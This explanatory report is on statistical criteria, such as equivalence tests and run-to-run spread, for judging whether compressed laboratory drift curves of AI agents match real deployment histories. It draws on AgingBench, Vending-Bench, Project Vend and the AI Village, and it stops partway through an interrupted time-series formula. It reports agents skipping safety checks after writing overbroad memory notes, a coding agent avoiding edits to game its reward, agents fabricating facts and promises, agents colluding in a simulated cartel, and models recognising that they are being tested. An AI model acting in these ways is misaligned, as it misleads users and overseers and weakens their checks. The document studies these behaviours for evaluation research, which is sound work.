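# Statistical criteria for judging whether compressed and real drift trajectories match

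## What is compared, and an example to follow

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a payment system or a code repository, that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Companies leave such agents running for months, and over that time an agent's behaviour can change unintentionally. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour relative to its behaviour at the start of use. Waiting half a year to learn how an agent drifts is slow, and any harmful drift could do damage in the meantime. Researchers therefore feed an agent months' worth of interactions within a few days and record how its behaviour changes. They must then judge whether the laboratory curve matches the curve of an agent in real use, which requires more than a visual comparison.

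### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most agents then run with those weights frozen, because continual updates are costly and complex, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains. Part of the input still changes, because software around the model stores text from past work and adds some of it to each new request. In the notation of *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the memory returns some context r(x, ℓ) for a request x after ℓ past interactions, and the agent draws its response y from π(y | x, r(x, ℓ)). The model π stays fixed throughout the deployment while the context r changes.

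The change can begin when the agent writes a note. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file, for a user who objected when the agent stopped to ask for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for later sessions, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. The researchers loaded the notes into fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, in which a check would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66 to 81% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%; without memory, both rates were below 1%. Loading the raw transcript instead of the note still gave rates of 10 to 60%, so part of the effect arises when the model reads a memory, even an accurate one.

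Summarising can also introduce errors. In a case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an agent's memory held two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance and the other promising a colleague £25,000. The software condensed them into a range "for European staff", and when a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which neither email supported. In the conceptual paper *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. They note that such errors persist and accumulate, whereas a bad search in a fixed archive affects one answer.

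Search matters too, because a growing store changes what the same request retrieves. An assistant at a medical practice may hold months of notes on one diabetic patient and retrieve them when another diabetic patient asks about medication. This can happen even if every note is correct. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) found that answers got worse as similar entries accumulated, even when the right fact was still in the store.

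Continued training can also cause drift, by changing the model's weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell until the staff noticed and changed the reward. A variant that takes less computation leaves the main model unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained an adapter every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as good.

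The available evidence does not establish that each route leaves its own shape on the curve. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues found that models trained on tasks of their own making grew less safe gradually over 200 steps, whereas a simulated customer-service agent with a memory held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it linked refunds with good ratings. This contrast rests on very few curves, and the service agent faced only ten test queries at each checkpoint. Other results don't fit the pattern. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent accumulated and reused its own experience over more than 800 steps, and the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose slowly from about 52% to over 55%, never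 returning to its starting level. Three of Kongsilp's agents, by contrast, collapsed after a single night of training.

### Trajectories, runs and histories

A behavioural measure is a number that a fixed procedure derives from an agent's actions or answers. A drift trajectory is the sequence of values of one such measure along a stated clock. The clock is the quantity on the horizontal axis, such as interactions, memory updates or calendar days, and whether two trajectories match can depend on which clock is used.

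Raw counts of mistakes in daily work make a poor measure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from a period when the company was nearing collapse. Violations accumulated for agents both with and without a memory, because the mail itself was growing in volume and becoming more sensitive. They therefore saved copies of the memory at successive points in the stream and tested each copy with the same probes, or fixed questions. The agent could not store anything new during these tests, so only the memory varied from one copy to the next.

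A compressed run is a laboratory run that puts an agent through weeks or months of interactions in hours or days. Kongsilp's agents went through 127 simulated lives, some a year long, in about 1,300 hours of run time. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts in their original order to agents that act only occasionally. Compression also lets researchers run the same half-year twenty times without harming real customers when a run goes badly. But something has to stand in for the people. Jackson and colleagues, who train Composer on simulated coding environments as well as on live use, find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it.

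The other side of the comparison is the deployment history. It records a single run of one real agent in use, including any changes people made to the agent along the way.

That matters because agents under the same conditions do not always drift alike. Run-to-run spread is how much trajectories differ between runs that start under the same conditions. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, five agents practised shopping for 14 days with the same settings and differed only by chance, in the tasks they met, the simulated shopper's reactions and the randomness of their own answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, two of them finished at 55 and 57 and the other three between 0 and 3. Their mean was 22.5, which was far from every agent's score. Five other agents in the same experiment, which learned only from attempts that had truly succeeded, finished at 62 with a standard deviation of about 1. The size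 of the spread is therefore itself a finding about a set-up, and measuring it takes more than one run.

### Three questions behind the word "match"

Someone who says that a laboratory curve matches a real one may be answering any of three questions.

The question here is whether the deployment's history could have come from the laboratory set-up. To answer it, we treat the deployment as one more run and compare it with the spread of single laboratory runs. When that spread is wide, very different histories can pass. For example, the scores of Kongsilp's five shoppers are so scattered that a real agent scoring 2 and a real agent scoring 55 would both fit among them.

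The question is whether two average curves are close enough: the typical course of drift in the laboratory, and the typical course across all the deployments that might have taken place under the same conditions. With enough runs, the laboratory average can be estimated as precisely as needed, but those runs don't improve the estimate of the deployment average, which is imprecise when it rests on a single history. Judging closeness also requires an equivalence margin, set in advance, which is the largest difference between two trajectories that still counts as unimportant.

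Do laboratory results predict drift in the next deployment? That deployment has no history yet, and it may involve other customers or another version of the model. A set-up that matches past deployments may still predict the next one badly, particularly if somebody adjusted it until it fitted the past. Conversely, a laboratory whose curves always ran 4 points too low would fail a 3-point test of closeness, but anyone who knew about the error could add 4 and forecast well.

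A claim of a match is therefore incomplete without a stated question and margin. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, apply the same requirement to language models that stand in for people in survey experiments, and show that a pass may mean little even when the margin is explicit. GPT-4's predictions came within the margin of the human result on 58 of 156 comparisons, but on 42 of those 58, a dummy that always predicted no effect also passed. Similarly, if a real agent hardly drifted, a laboratory agent incapable of changing would match it very well.

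### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

The usual statistical test assumes that two groups do not differ and measures the evidence against that assumption. If the evidence is weak, the result is "not significant", which does not show that the groups are the same. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the calculated sample size was 1,800. The investigators found no significant difference and called the treatments equally effective. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, included gaps in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

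The same mistake is easy to make with small sets of compressed runs. Another five of Kongsilp's agents, which learned from a more careful reading of users' reactions, averaged 45.1 after 14 days, while the five that learned from true outcomes averaged 62.8. A t-test, the standard comparison of two means, gave a result far from significance (p = 0.19), even though the means were almost 18 points apart. One agent in the lower-scoring group had collapsed to 0, which widened the spread so much that the t-test did not detect the difference. A test on ranks, which is less sensitive to a single extreme value, did detect it (p = 0.01).

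Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, pointed out a problem with counting "no significant difference" as a pass. A weaker test makes a pass more likely, so a laboratory can improve its chances by running fewer agents. They proposed reversing the burden of proof by assuming that model and reality differ by more than the margin, and accepting the model only if the data rule that out. They tried this on a model of forest growth. In the usual form of the test, which *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applies to repeated experiments, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margin.

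A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give different results, as in these made-up examples with a margin of 3 points either side of zero. An interval from −1 to +2 contains zero and stays inside the margin, so no difference is detected and the two are equivalent. An interval from −4 to +5 also contains zero but extends beyond the margin, so it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. An interval from +0.5 to +1.5 excludes zero but stays inside the margin, so there is a real difference that is too small to matter.

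*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports, for each comparison that finds no drift, how large a drift could have gone undetected. One of its cases shows that even a well-measured null result may not hold in deployment, where conditions can differ from those tested. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared its answers to questions about self-interest with those of a copy trained only on sound advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the share of acceptable answers differed by 1.2 points, with an interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave a drop of 30 points.

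### The refund agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A shop uses an agent to answer refund requests, and the agent keeps notes on past cases. It handles 100 requests a week for 13 weeks, then 300 a week for another 13, for a total of 5,200 requests over 26 weeks. The behavioural measure is the share of 1,000 fixed test requests that a copy of the agent answers in ways that violate the shop's policy. Testing a copy keeps the test requests out of the real agent's notes.

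The laboratory makes twenty compressed runs. Each covers 5,200 requests at a steady pace over two days, a 91-fold compression of 26 weeks (182 days). The equivalence margin is 3 percentage points.

| Requests answered | Laboratory time | Deployment time | Laboratory mean, 20 runs | Run-to-run standard deviation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 2% | – | – |
| 1,300 | 12 hours | week 13 | 4% | 1 point | 4% |
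| 2,600 | 24 hours | about week 17 | 6% | 1.3 points | – |
| 5,200 | 48 hours | week 26 | 10% | 2 points | 13% |

A dash means the example has no figure. The deployment has only two readings, which are paired with laboratory readings by number of requests answered. Pairing by calendar time would match week 13, halfway through the deployment, with the halfway point of the laboratory run, where the mean is 6% rather than 4%.

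The standard deviations in the table describe single runs. At 5,200 requests, a typical run ends about 2 points from the mean of 10%. The mean of twenty runs has a standard error of 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. The standard deviation is the one to use when judging whether the deployment could have been one of the runs. The standard error measures how precise the laboratory average is, and the deployment has no equivalent because a single agent supplied both readings.

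The week-26 reading is also more informative than the week-13 reading. A laboratory agent that never drifted would stay at 2% throughout. It would be 2 points below the deployment at week 13, which is within the margin, and 11 points below at week 26.

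## Compressed laboratory runs: what they record and what they leave out

The laboratory figures for the refund agent came from twenty invented runs. Few real experiments have produced drift curves so far, and they differ widely in how much of a deployment they recreate. Some give an agent a prewritten history, and others place it in a simulated business that responds to its actions. Shorter experiments put an agent under strong pressure for a few dozen steps at most.

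### A history written in advance

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench, a benchmark that treats a deployment as a series of dated sessions between a user and an assistant. A generator writes all the conversations beforehand. It hides in them facts about the user, such as a library membership number, along with later changes to some facts and similar facts about other people. The agent's memory then takes in the sessions in order, by the rule

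M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

where M(t) is the memory at session t, H(t) is that session's dialogue, U is the memory software's procedure for writing, and θ is its settings, including the language model that does the writing. At set checkpoints the researchers freeze the memory and use probes to ask about the hidden facts. A fixed rule scores each answer against a key, so the scoring cannot drift along with the agent.

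The benchmark separates four kinds of ageing. Compression ageing is the share of facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint. Interference ageing is the fall in accuracy on facts still in memory. Revision ageing is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. Maintenance ageing is the extra loss that follows an operator's action, such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

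Zhu and colleagues made over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, with ten memory systems and six models. Their main runs had 50 sessions and ten checkpoints, from session 8 to session 50. Accuracy generally fell, but the size of the fall depended on the pairing of memory and model:

| How the agent remembers | GPT-4o mini, session 8 → 50 | GPT-6 Luna, session 8 → 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% |
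| Search over the raw history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% |
| Notebook the model edits itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% |
| Summary of older sessions plus the latest one | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% |

With the newer model, the decline almost disappeared when the model read the whole history or kept its own notebook. The newer model made little difference when it relied on search, because even a better model cannot use a passage that the search fails to return. A laboratory that runs a cheaper model than the deployed one could therefore record a steep decline where the deployed model would show almost none.

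These percentages are averages over 18 timelines, and a single memory can change far more abruptly. In one timeline, a user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand. GPT-4o mini recorded the brand as a shop, and from session 12 it answered the question with a neighbour's favourite. After session 24, one update deleted 86 notes and left 5. Nobody had intervened, so a sudden jump in a curve can occur without an outside event.

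AgingBench speeds up a deployment by putting as much competing material into its 50-session histories as into its 200-session ones, so each session carries a heavier load. A curve plotted against sessions therefore falls faster than it would at the lighter load. The questions are also easier for the agent than real work would be. When Zhu and colleagues turned them into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy dropped from the earliest sessions.

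The bigger limitation is that each session's script includes the assistant's lines, so a wrong answer at session 12 has no effect on session 13. AgingBench therefore cannot produce a feedback loop like the one in which the simulated customer-service agent came to link refunds with good ratings.

### A simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent emailed suppliers, set prices and had the machine restocked. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from price, weather and day of the week. The agent's actions each day affected its position the next day.

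Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, except for one tool that skipped to the next morning. A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours. Agents reached different simulated dates under the message cap, because a thousand 5-minute tool calls cover three and a half days and a thousand 5-hour calls cover about seven months. The longest run reached day 222. The average curve is therefore based on fewer runs at later dates, and some of the runs that drop out are failures.

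Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a mean net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. One of Gemini 1.5 Flash's runs did well, while the other four failed within days. Failures often began with a small mistake. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain date, try to restock that morning before the goods had arrived, and conclude that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Claude reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Most runs that went off course like this never recovered, though one Gemini 2.0 Flash run did after hundreds of idle messages.

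The breakdowns did not track when the context window filled up, although that was the obvious possible cause. Backlund and Petersson capped the window, the amount of recent text the model could see, at 30,000 tokens (pieces of words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was full by day 51 on average, but its sales stopped on day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because with nine points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The 51-day gap is more persuasive, as is the finding that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

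These results come from older models. Vending-Bench 2 runs every model for a full simulated year, so the runs no longer cover unequal periods. According to Epoch AI, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores the agent by its average final balance over five runs. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported a balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

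A bank balance is a poor measure of drift. It can keep rising while the agent's conduct gets worse, or fall because a supplier went bankrupt. A daily record of which tools the agent used is closer to a behavioural measure. In the original experiment, tool use declined over time for every model, most visibly for o3-mini, whose net worth levelled off and then fell.

### Short runs under pressure

An agent may also abandon its goal because the text in front of it keeps pushing the other way. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated fund, then sent them news and messages from stakeholders that favoured cutting emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step as

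GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

which is 0 when all the money follows the goal and 1 when none does. Over 30 steps, with ten runs per model, GPT-4o mini drifted and the newer models hardly moved.

The newer models behaved differently when they took over a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal within the ten remaining steps. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the experiment shows that inheriting a history can cause drift but gives little idea how often it would. An inherited history had a different effect in a second setting, a simulated emergency room.

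This matters for any deployment that has changed models. Suppose the refund agent had moved to a newer model in week 13. A laboratory that started the newer model with an empty memory might find no drift, and that result would be correct for an agent that starts the same way.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift can settle at a level instead of growing without end. At each turn of a conversation they compared a model's probabilities for the next piece of text with those of GPT-4.1, which they told the original goal. The gap D between the two is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree. They describe its course as

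D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is a systematic push or pull, η is noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. To find the resting level they fitted a line to the changes, ΔD = a + bD. If b is negative, high values tend to fall back, and D stops changing on average at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B that level was 20.4, or 17.6 with reminders.

The reminders worked for most of the models, but the evidence for a resting level is weak. The conversations were only about eight to ten turns long, which is too short to tell a plateau from a slow climb. The fit is also biased towards finding one, because D appears on both sides of the equation, so random error in measuring it pushes b below zero even when the true value wanders freely. Since D measures distance from GPT-4.1, much of it may be a constant difference between the two models that was there from the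 first turn. A refund agent could hold steady by this measure in every conversation while its notes got worse from month to month.

### Curves from a modelled simulation

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports what appear to be the longest drift curves, covering 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance over "equivalent" periods of 3 to 18 months. Stability falls slowly at first and then faster. Drifted systems have a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

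The months are nominal. The median workflow had 127 interactions, which is about 1.4 a day over three months, or about one every four days over 18 months. Half the workflows were shorter, so the curves out to 500 interactions depend on the longer ones.

The results are also projections. Rath modelled systems with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and set the correct outcomes through the simulation's own parameters. The finding that drift speeds up therefore describes Rath's model and has not been checked against deployment records. The p-values below 0.001 don't help, because simulating more workflows can shrink a p-value. Some of the contrasts are also partly circular. Rath classified systems as drifted using a composite index that includes how often humans intervened, then reported that humans intervened three times as often in drifted systems.

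Rath's work may be useful as a source of hypotheses, such as that drift reinforces itself. But as the laboratory side of a comparison, it would provide no information beyond the assumptions built into it.

### What stands in for people, time and repairs

Most laboratories have a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well language models substitute for people in this role. They recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

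The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also gave more details at once and were less likely to blame the agent for problems. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more like theirs, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

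The people were also playing a part, and each conversation covered a single task, so the study measures a gap in level and does not directly measure drift. Subtracting the starting value would remove the gap if it stayed constant throughout a run, but there is good reason to doubt that it would stay constant. In the coding experiment described earlier, the agent wrote overbroad notes because a user objected to being asked for confirmation. A simulated user who seldom objects would give the agent fewer occasions to write such notes, and the difference would build up in memory.

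Trying several simulators is only a partial remedy. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) clustered descriptions of users' behaviour in 5,000 real conversations per task, and did the same for 24 simulators. On coding tasks, the best simulators diverged from real users by about 0.25, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users. Most simulators resembled one another, so agreement between two of them may reflect a shared error. Combining simulators that differed in behaviour brought the mixture closer to real users.

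Idle time is easier to simulate, but researchers have to build it in deliberately. AgingBench's sessions have dates, and nothing happens between them. In simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench and *AutoVend* (2026), costs and events accumulate whether or not the agent acts. Idle time could matter for the refund agent. If the shop's software condensed the agent's notes every night, it would do so 182 times during the deployment but only twice in a two-day laboratory run, unless someone tied the job to the simulated date.

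Outside events raise a similar problem, since a simulation contains only the ones its designers thought of. *AhaBench* (2026) has agents run a vending business for up to 365 simulated days, either undisturbed or with refunds, phishing emails and broken machines. Comparing the two settings gives an estimate of the effect of those incidents, but not of any others.

Compressed laboratory runs usually leave out operators' repairs. In o3-mini's worst vending run, the agent began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. It stayed stuck for about 1,300 messages, and the only response it got was an automatic prompt to continue. The owner of a real machine would probably have restarted it, and the agents running the seven real machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) can ask the company for help with ordering and restocking. Laboratory curves may therefore show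 a long collapse where a deployment history would show a brief dip.

The agent may also realise that it is in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that in a July 2026 round of Vending-Bench tests, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew this. If a model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are imaginary, simulating customers and calendars more realistically won't fully remove the difference between simulated and real runs.

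### Finding causes and measuring spread

A laboratory can run the same history twice and change one thing, which isn't possible in a deployment. At session 30 of one run, Zhu and colleagues kept the stored memory as it was and switched to another model for all later writing, while the original model went on answering the questions. A paired run without the switch served as the control.

When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18 percentage points more of its stored facts than the control did. When Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, it lost 21 points fewer than the control. Switching to a newer model did not always help. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a running summary from Haiku 4.5, the summary lost 64 points more than the control. Stores that agents search hardly changed. The same maintenance event can therefore cause a large step in one agent's curve and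 no visible change in another's.

The results also vary widely around the averages. For one kind of summary, begun by GPT-6 Luna and continued by GPT-4o mini, the mean extra loss was 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50 across timelines. A standard deviation that large is possible only if the swap reduced the loss of facts in some timelines. A single deployment in which the swap did no harm would therefore be consistent with the laboratory average.

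"Spread" means different things in different experiments. Zhu and colleagues measured variation between histories with different content, and kept randomness in the models' answers low. Kongsilp's shopping agents differed only by chance. In Vending-Bench, the suppliers add more randomness because, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out, a language model writes their replies. If the refund laboratory replays the shop's actual requests, the relevant spread is the variation between repeated runs of that one history. If it makes up new requests, the spread should also include differences between histories.

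Five runs, the usual number in the vending experiments, are too few to measure the spread between runs well. Suppose the refund laboratory had made only five runs and found a standard deviation of 2 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 1.2 to 5.7. The deployment's final reading, 3 points above the laboratory mean, would be unusual if the true value were 1.2 but ordinary if it were 5.7. With twenty runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.9. More runs need not cost much. In AgingBench, 18 timelines with one memory system and one model cost roughly $1 to $18 in model calls, not counting answers reused from earlier runs.

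But more runs would not explain those 3 points. If the laboratory repeated the experiment with ruder customers and violations rose from 10% to 13%, that would show that rude customers could be the cause. It would take the shop's own records to tell whether its customers were actually rude or whether the busier second half of the deployment was to blame.

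## Histories of deployed agents: what they record and what disturbs them

Some of the longest public records of deployed agents come from small shops, radio stations and a group of agents sharing a chat room. Operators changed the models, tools and instructions during these deployments, often because something had gone wrong. The records are therefore observational evidence, like the case notes of patients whose doctor changes the prescription whenever they get worse. A curve drawn from them combines the agent's drift with the effects of everything people did to the agent and its surroundings.

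### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its full history would have been too long for its context window, so it kept notes on things like balances and expected cash flow.

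The first phase lasted about a month, during which the shop's net value fell. It fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius's behaviour also fluctuated. When an employee questioned the staff discount, given that nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a prank to explain its behaviour. Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

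Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the agent also gained customer-records software, a web browser, a display of what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. San Francisco got a second machine, and New York and London got one each. Anthropic's profit chart marks several of these events but combines the profits of all locations, and the staff kept adjusting the system throughout.

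Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on discounts. After Seymour started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full price of an item. Someone who tracked only discounts would have recorded a large improvement from the day Seymour started. Seymour also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour.

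Customers' behavior changed too. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that most of its deployments faced several attempts a day to trick the agent. Anthropic's employees later tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which the company lists, along with better prompts, as a reason unwise discounts became rarer. With less pressure from customers, even an unchanged agent would have given fewer discounts.

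When the testing slackened, Anthropic brought in Wall Street Journal reporters to try the set-ups from both phases. The reporters' machine went bankrupt after they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The profits at Anthropic therefore depended on both the agent and its particular customers, who by then had mostly stopped testing it.

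The shop seems to have kept improving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, as saying that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, Petersson doubted that people could do much better. In August 2025, by contrast, none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. Petersson's account is only an impression, however, with no series of measurements to compare with a laboratory curve.

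### The AI Village

The AI Village gives each of several models its own computer, internet access and a place in a shared group chat, then sets them a goal such as raising money for charity. From April to December 2025 it put 19 models through 16 goals. AI Digest, the research group behind the project, logs the changes by date:

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Four agents start on the first goal, running 2 hours a day |
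| 15–24 April | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leave; GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro join |
| 26 June–16 July | Agents run competing online shops; partway through, the organisers close the chat to people |
| 18 July | Running time rises to 3 hours a day |
| 18 August | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join |
| 8 September | Claude Opus 4 leaves |
| 22 October | Running time rises to 4 hours a day |
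| 29 October | Grok 4 leaves |

Three of the original four agents were gone by day 23. The agents worked only on weekdays, for a total of 10 hours per calendar week in April and 20 by late October. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that in 2026 the project grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

The Village's results improved greatly over 2025, mostly because newer models replaced older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 games and made 8 exhibits. These figures compare two models working side by side, so they don't show how either had changed since it joined. The Village's average performance could rise even if every agent in it were slowly getting worse.

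The logs are better evidence of how a single change happens. After every 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when the file grows too long. Kozobarich traces one case in which agents had built a web page to help poor households find benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity replied with a polite, probably automatic, refusal. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest, and their memory file included an instruction to mention it in later messages. By the end of the campaign they were writing that Heifer's teams used the page to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Laboratory agents corrupt facts in much the same way when they summarise repeatedly, but these agents also emailed the error to strangers.

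The organisers also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning from across the whole record and found 64 cases (about 6 in 10,000) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This rate pools many models over nine months and excludes fabrications without a stated intention, which the organisers also observed.

Each model has only one running copy in the Village, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro logged so many software faults, most of them its own misclicks, that it came to expect the next misclick to be a fault too. The organisers ask whether a fresh copy would have done the same, but they can't tell from their record. They describe it as a set of existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often.

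### Radio stations, a boutique and fifteen start-ups

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of radio stations, and their histories come closer to a drift trajectory. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes four stations that started with the same prompt and $20 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best presenter. After 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with jokey songs, and later it lapsed into corporate jargon. Its catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", went from 80 to 229 uses a day and appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Grok repeated one weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days. The equal lengths may be a coincidence, or a shared cause, such as a software change, may have started or ended both spells.

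Anyone could count a phrase in a laboratory agent's output the same way as in the broadcasts, but the content of the broadcasts is harder to reproduce. Claude Haiku 4.5 began using its station for political protest after a shooting in Minneapolis, and Andon Labs thinks it would have taken up a different cause if the news had been different. A compressed run with other news might reproduce the turn to protest and still fail a test that counted mentions of that shooting. The GPT station named real political figures or bodies only 1.3 times a day on average. With one station per model, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the stations comes from the models and how much from chance.

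Andon Market, the company's boutique in San Francisco, is managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, recounts that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. The policy had been in Luna's memory all along, but Luna had failed to retrieve it, as happened with some of the laboratory memories.

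It is less clear how Luna behaved in the meantime. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, staff were late 27 times and Luna's only response was some form of "no worries". Stan writes that Luna spent months issuing progressively firmer warnings and arranged extra training. The two accounts may describe different workers or different weeks, but a trajectory drawn from press reports could show Luna as either equally lenient throughout or increasingly strict, and only the message logs could settle which is right.

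Repeated real deployments of one model are rare. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and launched on 30 November 2026. All fifteen lost money. The five run by GPT-6.2 Astra lost between $18 and $254, with a mean of $89 and a standard deviation of about $95. Each agent chose its own line of business, so the spread reflects that choice as well as luck, and 77 hours is too short to show much drift. Still, with a standard deviation larger than the mean loss, any one of the five would have been a poor guide to the others.

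### Dividing a history at its interventions

A history with known changes can be split at each of them. Analysts call the result an interrupted time series. With one intervention at time T, the usual model is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·S(t) + d·(t − T)·S(t) + error

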